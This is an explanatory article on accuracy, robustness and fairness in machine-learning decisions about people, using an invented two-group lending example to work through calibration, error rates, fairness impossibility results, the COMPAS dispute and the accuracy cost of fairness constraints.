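# Accuracy, robustness and fairness in machine-learning decisions about people

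## How a model makes decisions about people, and what is asked of it

Banks, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud inspector. A model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases. It takes facts about a new person and returns a prediction, which the organisation acts on.

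People want such a model to be accurate, meaning that its predictions are mostly correct, and robust, meaning that it keeps working when the data or the world changes. They also want it to treat people fairly regardless of sex or ethnic origin. Someone the model turns down may want to know how to get a different decision, which researchers call algorithmic recourse. Improving a model in one of these respects can make it worse in another, and much of the research on the subject aims to measure by how much.

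The EU's AI Act makes some of these requirements law. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. No numerical threshold is given for "appropriate". For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027.

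### From past records to a yes or no

A lender, for example, has records of each past borrower's features, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history, and of the outcome, which is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm is used to find patterns that connect the features to the outcome and to produce a score for each new applicant. Ideally the score equals the probability that a person with those features will repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write r(x) for the true probability of the outcome for someone with features x, and s(x) for the score, which may be only loosely related to r(x).

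The usual way to turn a score into a decision is to pick a cutoff and approve everyone above it. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online lending platform where no human is involved in this step. In other settings, a person sees the score and then decides. Some American judges, for instance, receive a defendant's risk score and mentally adjust it before making their decision.

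The right cutoff depends on the consequences of mistakes. Suppose the lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. Lending to someone who repays with probability p brings in p·g − (1 − p)·l on average, which is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l). The cutoff is 0.5 if the lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and 0.75 if it loses three times as much. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the general version, with a separate value for each of the four ways a decision can turn out. They show that if the scores are right and those values are the same for everyone, using one cutoff for all gives the best decision in every individual case. They add that the best cutoff for a bank may not be the best for society.

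Cutoffs show up in lending data. The St. Louis Fed's *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (2026) covers more than 30 million US applications for home-purchase mortgages between 2018 and 2024. Denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points where an applicant's debt payments reach 50% of income.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

In an invented example that later sections also use, a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. These are protected groups, meaning that their members share a trait on which the law restricts discrimination. For US credit, the eCFR's *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose* (2011), the opening section of Regulation B, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of one's rights under consumer credit law.

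The model gives every applicant a score of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2. The number who would repay is in brackets. A real lender could not know all of these numbers, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 700 (560) | 300 (240) | 1,000 (800) |
| 0.6 | 200 (120) | 300 (180) | 500 (300) |
| 0.2 | 100 (20) | 400 (80) | 500 (100) |
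| All | 1,000 (700) | 1,000 (500) | 2,000 (1,200) |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, so the base rate of repayment is 70% in A and 50% in B. The scores are also calibrated, which means that in each group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay, as do 60% of those with a score of 0.6 and 20% of those with a score of 0.2.

Now the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and an approved applicant who defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative. (Studies that predict default often count default as the "positive", which swaps the names.)

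| Result | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 680 | 420 | 1,100 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 220 | 180 | 400 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The lender gets 1,500 of 2,000 decisions right, an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy is similar in the two groups, at 76% in A and 74% in B, but the lender approves 90% of A and only 60% of B. Among people who would repay, it approves 97.1% in A and 84% in B, so a creditworthy member of B is more than five times as likely to be turned away as one in A. Among people who would default, it lends to 73% in A and 36% in B. Most of the mistakes in A are loans to people who would default, while refusals of good borrowers make up a far larger share of the mistakes in B.

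Nobody has deliberately skewed the results here. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the general point that when the spread of risk differs between groups, error rates will usually differ too, even if the model is right about each person's risk. Whether the result is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and there are several formal ones.

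Moving the cutoff does not help B. If defaults cost three times what good loans earn, the lender should approve only applicants scored at 0.8. It would then lend to 70% of A and 30% of B, and accuracy would fall to 70%. The stricter cutoff would still be the sensible choice for the lender. If a good loan counts as a gain of 1 and a default as a loss of 3, the cutoff of 0.5 loses 100 in total, while the stricter one earns 200. So even apart from fairness, accuracy is not quite what a lender wants to maximize.

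For this reason researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who defaults, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented lender's scores have an AUC of 0.76.

Calibration is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose the lender used only the base rates, scoring every member of A at 0.7 and every member of B at 0.5. Those scores would be calibrated in both groups. But if the lender required a score above 0.5, it would refuse everyone in B, including the 300 people who had scored 0.8 on their own records. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of scoring with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank could score people on neighbourhood alone, ignoring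 their income and credit history, and its scores would still be calibrated if the groups repaid at similar rates within each neighbourhood.

### What it means for the scores to be robust

All these figures hold only as long as the model's scores remain reliable. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a trained model's ability to keep making reliable predictions under specified changes in its input data. The changes must be specified because a model can withstand one sort and fail under another, and it helps to distinguish three sorts.

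One is a small change to a single person's input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines this formally. Take a classifier f, an input x with true label y, and a small distance ε. An adversarial example is another input x′, within ε of x, for which f(x′) is wrong. A common example, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) repeats, is an altered image of a stop sign that a model classifies as a speed limit. A loan applicant might get the same effect by moving money between accounts the day before applying. A typing error could also do it by accident. Any cutoff makes decisions about people near it fragile in this sense. At the jump that the St. Louis Fed found, a household with debt payments at 49.9% of income has better prospects than a nearly identical one at 50.1%.

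Another problem is distribution shift, a change in the whole population. The people who apply next year may not resemble those in the records, or people with the same features may behave differently. Suppose a recession comes and only 40% of applicants with a score of 0.6 now repay, but the lender still approves them. Of the 500 loans at that score, 300 now fail instead of 200, and overall accuracy drops from 75% to 70%. It drops further in B, to 68%, than in A, where it is 72%, because more of B's applicants have that score. Real credit markets do change this fast. According to the St. Louis Fed, rising interest rates in 2022 and 2023 increased applicants' debt-to-income ratios, which pushed mortgage denials from 12.2% to 15.7% of applications. A model fitted to 2021 applicants would have been applied to a rather different group two years later.

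Training records can also contain faults, and planting them on purpose is called data poisoning. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) measures robustness against it for one person at a time, as the smallest number of training labels that would have to change to flip that person's prediction. Suppose the lender's model scores people by the recorded repayment rate of past borrowers like them, and the table above is its training data. Of the 500 people in the middle row, 300 repaid. If 50 of those records, or 2.5% of the whole table, are changed from "repaid" to "defaulted", the rate falls to exactly 0.5, which no longer clears the cutoff. As a result, 500 people are refused loans, 300 of them in group B. The paper also suggests using the number to contest a decision, which seems sensible, because a refusal that depends on a handful of old labels is poorly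 supported.

### Why leaving out the protected trait does not close the gap

Even if every score is right and stays right, the lender still approves 90% of A and 60% of B. Deleting the protected trait from the data, a remedy that computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, would not change these rates, because the score can rest entirely on income, debts and credit history. Those features differ between the groups, so the scores do too. Of the 500 people who score 0.2, 400 belong to B, so a guess that an applicant with that score belongs to B would be right 80% of the time.

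A feature that gives away a protected trait in this manner is a proxy. Sometimes a single feature is enough, such as the name on a CV. Sometimes it takes a combination, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as a case where many weak hints add up to a person's gender. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, writing from inside the US lender Upstart, proposes a test for the single-feature kind. For each feature, find the range of values where the group's share is highest. Then ask how many times likelier a member of the group is than a non-member to fall in that range. Call this ratio B, and call the group's share of all applicants π. An organisation chooses how large a ratio it will tolerate, and the test flags the feature when the group's share in that range reaches

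T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

In the lender example, 40% of group B and 10% of group A have the lowest score. The ratio is 4 and π is one half, so T is 0.8, which is the share of people with that score who belong to group B. Sharma fixes the ratio because a fixed share would miss proxies for small groups. For the share to reach 95%, the ratio must be 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants and about 614 for one that makes up 3%. The test can still miss a proxy formed by a combination of features, since it looks at one feature at a time.

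Corbett-Davies and Goel see two problems with deleting the proxies as well: nearly every feature in common use is at least partly correlated with group membership, and some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate. In the lender example, removing everything that differs between the groups means removing the score. Everyone would then be assigned the overall repayment rate of 0.6, so the lender would approve all 2,000 applicants, and 800 would default instead of 400. Removing only some proxies has also worked poorly. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) reports experiments that removed sex and race and, on a census dataset, the features most correlated with them. Other models could still predict the missing traits well from the remaining features, and the classifiers became less accurate and no more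 equitable.

Disparities can also arise without proxies. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, distinguish two ways in which a better prediction method can affect groups unequally. It may reconstruct the excluded trait from the other features, or it may be flexible enough to find real relationships between those features and default that favour some groups over others. They used US mortgage data, and they explain in a summary for VoxEU that none of their models had race as an input. The models used combinations of features such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the extra disparity from machine learning came mainly from flexibility. If that is right, searching for proxies would miss most of it.

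Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a similar pattern in 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. With sensitive traits left out, a simple statistical model approved a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of the others, coincidentally the same ratio as in the invented example. A neural network, which can fit more complicated patterns, raised the AUC from 0.734 to 0.792 and lowered the ratio to 0.58.

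The causes of gaps in actual lending decisions are harder to separate. The St. Louis Fed found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be denied a mortgage, after adjusting for their finances and for the lender. Observable characteristics explained at most 41% of the gap. Coots and colleagues caution against treating the unexplained part of such a gap as a measure of discrimination, because the lender may have used information that the researchers lack.

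In their own audit, they had all the features the platform used but not its actual score, so they built two models of default risk from those features, one without race and gender and one with them. The platform had inferred both traits from names, which adds some noise. Including race and gender barely improved the ranking of borrowers, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667. But the model without them was miscalibrated, underestimating the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimating that of women. Leaving out race therefore slightly favoured Black applicants, while leaving out gender disadvantaged women. Including both traits would have lowered approvals of Black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points.

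The same thing happens to women in criminal justice, on a larger scale. Corbett-Davies and Goel studied COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where it scored defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending without considering gender. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a seven was about as risky as a man with a five. Wisconsin courts therefore use separate tools for men and women, which would be illegal for a US lender.

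## Definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Most formal definitions of fairness require some rate to be the same in every group, but they differ on which rate. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay, and let D = 1 mean that the lender approves the applicant. S is the applicant's score, and G is the applicant's group. The table applies five definitions to the invented lender, which approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

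| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 ∣ G) | 90% | 60% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 97.1% | 84% |
| Equalized odds | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) and P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 97.1% and 73.3% | 84% and 36% |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) | 75.6% | 70% |
| Calibration | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) = s for every score s | holds | holds |

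Demographic parity requires that each group receive a benefit in proportion to its share of the applicants. It ignores whether applicants repay, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider a serious flaw. A lender could approve the best 900 applicants in A and pick 900 members of B at random. The approval rates would match, but half of B's loans would default. This can happen unintentionally if the lender has few past records from B. Demographic parity would also forbid a lender who knew exactly who would repay from approving only those applicants, because that would mean approving 70% of A and 50% of B. Hardt and colleagues think such decisions can hardly count as discrimination.

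Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, and a perfect predictor always satisfies both. Equal opportunity reflects the moral idea that people who will repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who will default. Hardt and colleagues also like the incentives these criteria create. A lender that is bad at recognising good borrowers in one group cannot just turn them away, so it has a reason to collect better data about that group.

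Calibration and predictive parity concern what a decision-maker can infer from a score or an approval. A judge who knows that the same COMPAS score means a lower risk for women has a reason to treat men and women differently, and calibration would remove that reason. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. The lender's scores, for example, are calibrated, but a larger share of its approved applicants in A have the top score, so a larger share of them repay.

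### Why a lender cannot have them all

Chouldechova showed with a line of algebra that predictive parity and equalized odds conflict. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, so that pN of them would repay. The lender approves some share of these people, the true positive rate or TPR. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who repay. For each approved applicant who repays, there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV who default, which makes TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV bad loans in all. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

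FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this comes to (0.7/0.3) × (220/680) × (680/700) = 0.733, which matches the table.

If the lender achieves the same PPV and the same TPR in both groups, only p/(1 − p) still differs. It is 2.33 in A and 1 in B, so the false positive rate in A must be 2.33 times the rate in B. With a PPV of 0.75 and a TPR of 0.84, for example, the false positive rates are 65% and 28%. A better model can lower both rates, but the ratio between them stays the same. The rates can be equal only if the lender approves nobody or approves only people who would repay.

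Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for people who would default. The lender's scores fail the last two. Its good borrowers average 0.75 in A and 0.63 in B, and its defaulters average 0.59 in A and 0.37 in B.

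It is easy to see why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. So if repayers average u and defaulters average v, then

pu + (1 − p)v = p, which rearranges to v/(1 − u) = p/(1 − p).

If u and v are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless u = 1. In that case v must be 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

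When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them, though that score is useless for choosing between applicants. The theorem also applies to probabilities assigned without machine learning, such as those a loan officer writes down by hand.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both results grew out of an argument about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation that found the tool biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters got the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept those scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within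 two years. They counted anyone who scored five or more as "higher risk". A positive here is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive hurts the defendant, whereas in the lender example it gets the applicant a loan.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
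| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

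In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that COMPAS had predictive parity, the bottom row, where the groups are close. Chouldechova analysed the same data and confirmed both sides' numbers. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had predictive parity at any cutoff of four or above, but its error rates were unequal at every cutoff.

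A gap like this in false positive rates was unavoidable because 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. If COMPAS had identified white reoffenders as often as black ones, and its higher-risk ratings had been right equally often for both groups, most of the gap would have remained. Chouldechova's formula, applied to ProPublica's counts, gives a false positive rate in that case of 27% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants.

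Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores makes the disparity worse: among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. That seems a good answer, but another of its arguments is weaker. ProPublica calculated the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, as a measure that does not depend on base rates, and got 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. It concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But its own table shows the opposite, with 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffending and 63% of black defendants. Rearranging Chouldechova's formula shows that if PPV is equal across groups, the likelihood ratio must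 be lower in the group with the higher base rate.

ProPublica's regression is harder to interpret. It found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and whether they reoffended. But it did not include other topics on the COMPAS questionnaire, such as employment, housing and drug use. These could be legitimate predictors or proxies for race, and the regression does not show which. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reports an error in the two-year datasets, so the exact rates are less certain than the algebra that connects them.

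So both sides could be right about the numbers and still disagree about bias. Chouldechova suggests looking at how the label affects people. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, it adds more on average for black defendants who would not reoffend than for white defendants who would not. The difference is the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating added twelve months, ProPublica's rates would imply a difference of about two and a half months. If the rating led to job training instead, the same errors would benefit the people wrongly rated high-risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites this kind of reversal as a reason some philosophers refuse to judge a prediction apart from its use.

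### Does fairness require any of these criteria?

The impossibility results would matter less if some of the criteria were not requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that none of eleven criteria is a requirement, except perhaps calibration. He describes a prediction procedure that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates.

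In a simple example, each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then sent at random to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, a procedure uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method can do better, and this one ignores the room. Room A ends up with 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in the proportions given by their labels, the results are as follows.

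| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads, among those that land tails | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted tails, among those that land heads | 10% | 40% |
| Land heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of those that land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

In Hedden's example, calibration holds but the other ten criteria fail. They fail because the coins in room B have probabilities of heads closer to 0.5, which makes their outcomes harder to predict. Base rates do not explain the failures, since half the coins in each room land heads. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the same point about the spread of risk, but Hedden uses it to argue that fairness does not require any criterion that a perfectly fair procedure can violate.

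Hedden acknowledges that the rooms in his example have no history of oppression and do not affect which coin a person gets, while race can affect both a person's features and how others treat them. A violated criterion may still be evidence that something is unfair. The argument also covers only predictions. A lender might use fair predictions to make unfair decisions, and Hedden thinks the best remedy will sometimes be to leave the predictions alone and set a different cutoff for each group or change tax policy.

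Random assignment can produce large gaps in error rates between rooms of 20 people, but rooms of thousands would have nearly identical rates. So when two large real groups have very different error rates, group membership must be connected somehow to the features or the outcomes, and the coin example leaves out that connection.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label describes that particular coin, while an applicant's score is based on what similar people did. They think this difference matters morally, so a fairness criterion could be necessary for people even if it is unnecessary for coins. The objection has some merit, because an applicant who is certain to repay can still get a score of 0.6 if 40% of people like her did not. But Hedden also considers a case in which an algorithm scores people for something like loan default, and they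 are then assigned to rooms at random. The same gaps can appear between the rooms, and it is hard to see how anyone is worse off because of their room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another objection, by Lazar and Stone. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without making predictions unreasonably worse for everyone else. The difference in accuracy matters because of the group's actual history, so Hedden's example of people in rooms is irrelevant. This objection seems stronger because Lazar and Stone reject Hedden's assumption that a fairness criterion must hold in every imaginable case.

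In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu argues that calibration does not make a score mean the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. In the lender example, 180 of the 300 people in B with a score of 0.6 would repay. Suppose these 300 are 150 women, of whom 75 would repay, and 150 men, of whom 105 would. The score is calibrated for B as a whole, but the repayment rate is 50% for the women and 70% for the men. Should a woman in B be judged by the rate for B, for women in B, or for women of her age in B? Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One response is multicalibration, which requires calibration in many overlapping groups. Hu accepts that this may make individual predictions more accurate, but says it does not settle which group is the right one for a given person.

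According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King think that fairness means caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of a failure to do so. It is only initial evidence because the difference can also arise without such a failure. The lender uses the same cutoff for everyone, and so weighs the two mistakes identically, but it makes 11 false positives for every false negative in A and 2.25 in B. Hellman also uses this ratio and calls it suggestive for much the same reason, which is that it depends on base rates.

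Loi, Herlitz and Heidari first ask what justifies giving people different outcomes. They argue that people who are equal in that respect should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their sex or race. If a loan is justified by the fact that the person will repay it, this principle gives equalized odds. If something else justifies the loan, such as the person's past conduct, the comparison changes. The disagreement then becomes one about what people deserve, which statistics cannot settle.

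A last proposal, from Beigang's *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), is meant to remove the conflict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, the proposal compares matched pairs of people who differ only in the protected trait. Suppose that in the lender example two people match if they have the same score. This gives 300 pairs at 0.8, 200 at 0.6 and 100 at 0.2. Among these 1,200 people, the two groups have equal base rates, and the lender satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds. But the match leaves out 400 members of A with the top score and 300 members of B with the lowest, who account for much of the original difference between the groups. Whether they belong in the comparison depends on why B has lower scores.

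### Treating similar people similarly

All the criteria so far use only counts of scores, decisions and outcomes by group. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical counts even though they have different causes and one seems fairer than the other, so these criteria cannot tell them apart. Two other definitions start from the individual, and each needs something that the lender's records do not contain.

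Individual fairness is the principle that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should be treated similarly. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. The formal version comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Let M(x) be the probability that the lender approves person x, and let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 for how different x and y are for the purposes of lending. The lender is fair if, for every pair of people,

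|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

The rule assigns probabilities of approval because a hard cutoff treats people just above and just below it completely differently. Suppose d is the difference in score. The lender violates the condition by approving everyone with a score of 0.6 and nobody with a score of 0.2, because their approval probabilities differ by 1 while their scores differ by only 0.4. Dwork and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best rule that satisfies the condition. If a default costs as much as a good loan earns, that rule approves everyone with a score of 0.8, 80% of applicants with 0.6 and 40% with 0.2.

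Under that rule, 90% of A and 70% of B get loans, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. The gap can remain because individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the groups are close together under d. Dwork and colleagues measure the distance between groups as the average distance the members of one group would have to move to make that group look like the other. For the lender's two groups, that distance is 0.2.

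Whether the cutoff counts as fair depends almost entirely on the choice of d. If a regulator declared applicants with different scores completely dissimilar, the original cutoff would be fair. If it thought that B's lower scores reflected worse schools rather than worse character, it might treat a member of B at 0.6 as equal to a member of A at 0.8. The choice can't be settled from the records, which show who repaid but not who should be compared with whom. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They imagine a regulator imposing a metric or a civil rights organisation proposing one, with the metric public and open to revision.

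*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) considers asking a panel of experts to rate how similar the people are in a small sample of pairs. The experts would have to agree on the ratings. A sample also cannot guarantee the condition for every pair, so the paper uses a weaker kind of fairness.

### What would have happened to the same person in another group

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with herself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. For an applicant from B with features x, write D_B for the decision she gets and D_A for the one she would have got as a member of A. Fairness requires that

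P(D_B = 1 ∣ X = x, G = B) = P(D_A = 1 ∣ X = x, G = B).

Changing her group also changes any features in X that group membership affects. If belonging to B has lowered her income, the imagined version of her in A has a higher one. To work out D_A, the lender needs a causal model, a set of equations for how group membership and unobserved background factors produce each feature. The lender uses her actual features to estimate her background factors, switches her group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on group membership.

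Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. Charging by the colour of the car is unfair to them, even though the formula doesn't include race. If the equations are linear, adding race to the regression fixes the problem, because the insurer can then isolate the part of the preference for red that comes from aggression.

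Kusner and colleagues disagree with Hardt and colleagues about whether a perfectly accurate predictor is always fair. Suppose employers discriminate against group B, so its members lose their jobs more often and default on more loans. A lender who predicted every default correctly would satisfy equalized odds, the definition Hardt and colleagues proposed. It would not satisfy counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, because some of the members of B it refused would have kept their jobs and repaid had they belonged to group A. Much of the disagreement between the two definitions is over whether this is the lender's responsibility, which is a moral question.

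In practice, counterfactual fairness may add little to demographic parity, as *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues. It is easy to show that the first implies the second if nothing influences both group membership and the background factors. Each group then has the same mix of background factors, so a decision that would not change if a person's group were different is favourable equally often in each group. Hardt and colleagues' objection that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor therefore applies to counterfactual fairness too.

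Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to ask how a decision would differ if a person's race or sex were changed. In an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if being a man, socially, partly means being the sort of person whom others steer towards studying maths at college, then one cannot change someone's sex and leave the rest of the person as they were. Kusner and colleagues reply that changing a person's race in a model is shorthand for many more specific changes. Researchers can already make some of these, for instance by randomising the names on job applications.

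Even if the question makes sense, data cannot fully answer it. In a study of 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues thought that race and sex influenced every feature they had, including test scores and earlier grades. So they assumed a hidden variable called "knowledge" and predicted first-year grades from their estimate of it, with some loss of accuracy. Nobody has measured this variable, and its independence from race and sex is also an assumption.

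An invented example shows why more data would not be enough. Suppose half of A's applicants have savings of $20,000 and half have $10,000, while half of B's have $10,000 and half have nothing. One possible explanation is that belonging to B reduces everyone's savings by $10,000. Another is that half of all people would save $10,000 in either group, while the other half would save $20,000 in A and nothing in B. Both explanations fit the figures exactly, and would still fit them if an experimenter could assign people to groups at random.

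A lender that requires $15,000 refuses a member of B who has $10,000. Under the first story, she would have had $20,000 if she had belonged to A, so the refusal is unfair to her. Under the second, she would still have had $10,000 and been refused. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are in general unfalsifiable. They recommend treating any causal model as provisional, and point to a method for making decisions approximately fair under several competing models at once.

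## What fairness constraints cost in accuracy

For a fixed population and a fixed set of features, a fairness constraint cannot raise the accuracy of the best possible decision rule, because the rules that satisfy the constraint are a subset of all the available rules. If the most accurate rule already satisfies the constraint, the best achievable accuracy stays the same; otherwise it falls.

In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) describe the trade-off between fairness and performance with a curve that gives the smallest possible loss of performance at each level of fairness. The curve is a Pareto frontier, meaning that a decision rule on it cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. When fairness is measured by the gap in approval rates, they prove that the curve is convex, so each further step of the same size towards equal rates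 loses at least as much performance as the one before.

The invented lender approves 90% of applicants in A and 60% in B, with an accuracy of 75%. Refusing the 200 applicants in A who score 0.6 would shrink the gap in approval rates from 30 points to 10 and lower accuracy by only 2 points, because 120 of them would repay and 80 would default. Closing the remaining gap would lower accuracy by another 3 points, because the lender would have to refuse people in A who score 0.8 or approve people in B who score 0.2.

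According to Menon and Williamson, a fairness constraint reduces accuracy more when the features that predict the outcome also predict the protected trait. If the features that predict repayment are useless for guessing someone's group, the constraint has little effect. The lender's scores predict group fairly well, because most people with high scores belong to A and most people with low scores belong to B.

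### Separate cutoffs for separate groups

The best rule under a fairness constraint usually has a different cutoff for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the lender does best by approving the highest scorers in each group, and the cutoff will generally differ between groups.

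When a judge deciding which defendants to detain before trial must keep false positive rates equal across groups, any rule other than a risk cutoff within each group can be improved. A false positive here is a detained person who would not have committed a violent crime. If the rule detains some low-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group, detaining ten of the higher-risk people instead of ten of the low-risk people reduces the number of false positives. The judge can therefore detain slightly more than ten higher-risk people for every ten low-risk people released, which prevents more crime without changing the false positive rate.

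Hardt and colleagues derive separate cutoffs for equal opportunity too. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match across groups, and a pair of cutoffs that equalizes one usually won't equalize the other. The lender may then have to decide some applications by lottery. The group whose repayment is harder to predict limits how accurate the lender's decisions can be for everyone.

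They also prove that the best rule under any of these constraints needs only the best unconstrained score and the person's group. So a lender can train its model for accuracy alone and choose the cutoffs afterwards, a method called post-processing. If the scores are nearly right, the resulting rule is nearly optimal.

The table gives the most accurate rule for the invented lender under each constraint. "Good borrowers" are applicants who would repay.

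| Constraint | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers approved in A | Good borrowers approved in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 97.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 74.7% | 60% | 84% | 84% | 73.5% |
| Demographic parity at 60% | 60% | 60% | 68.6% | 84% | 70% |
| Demographic parity at 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 88% | 70% |
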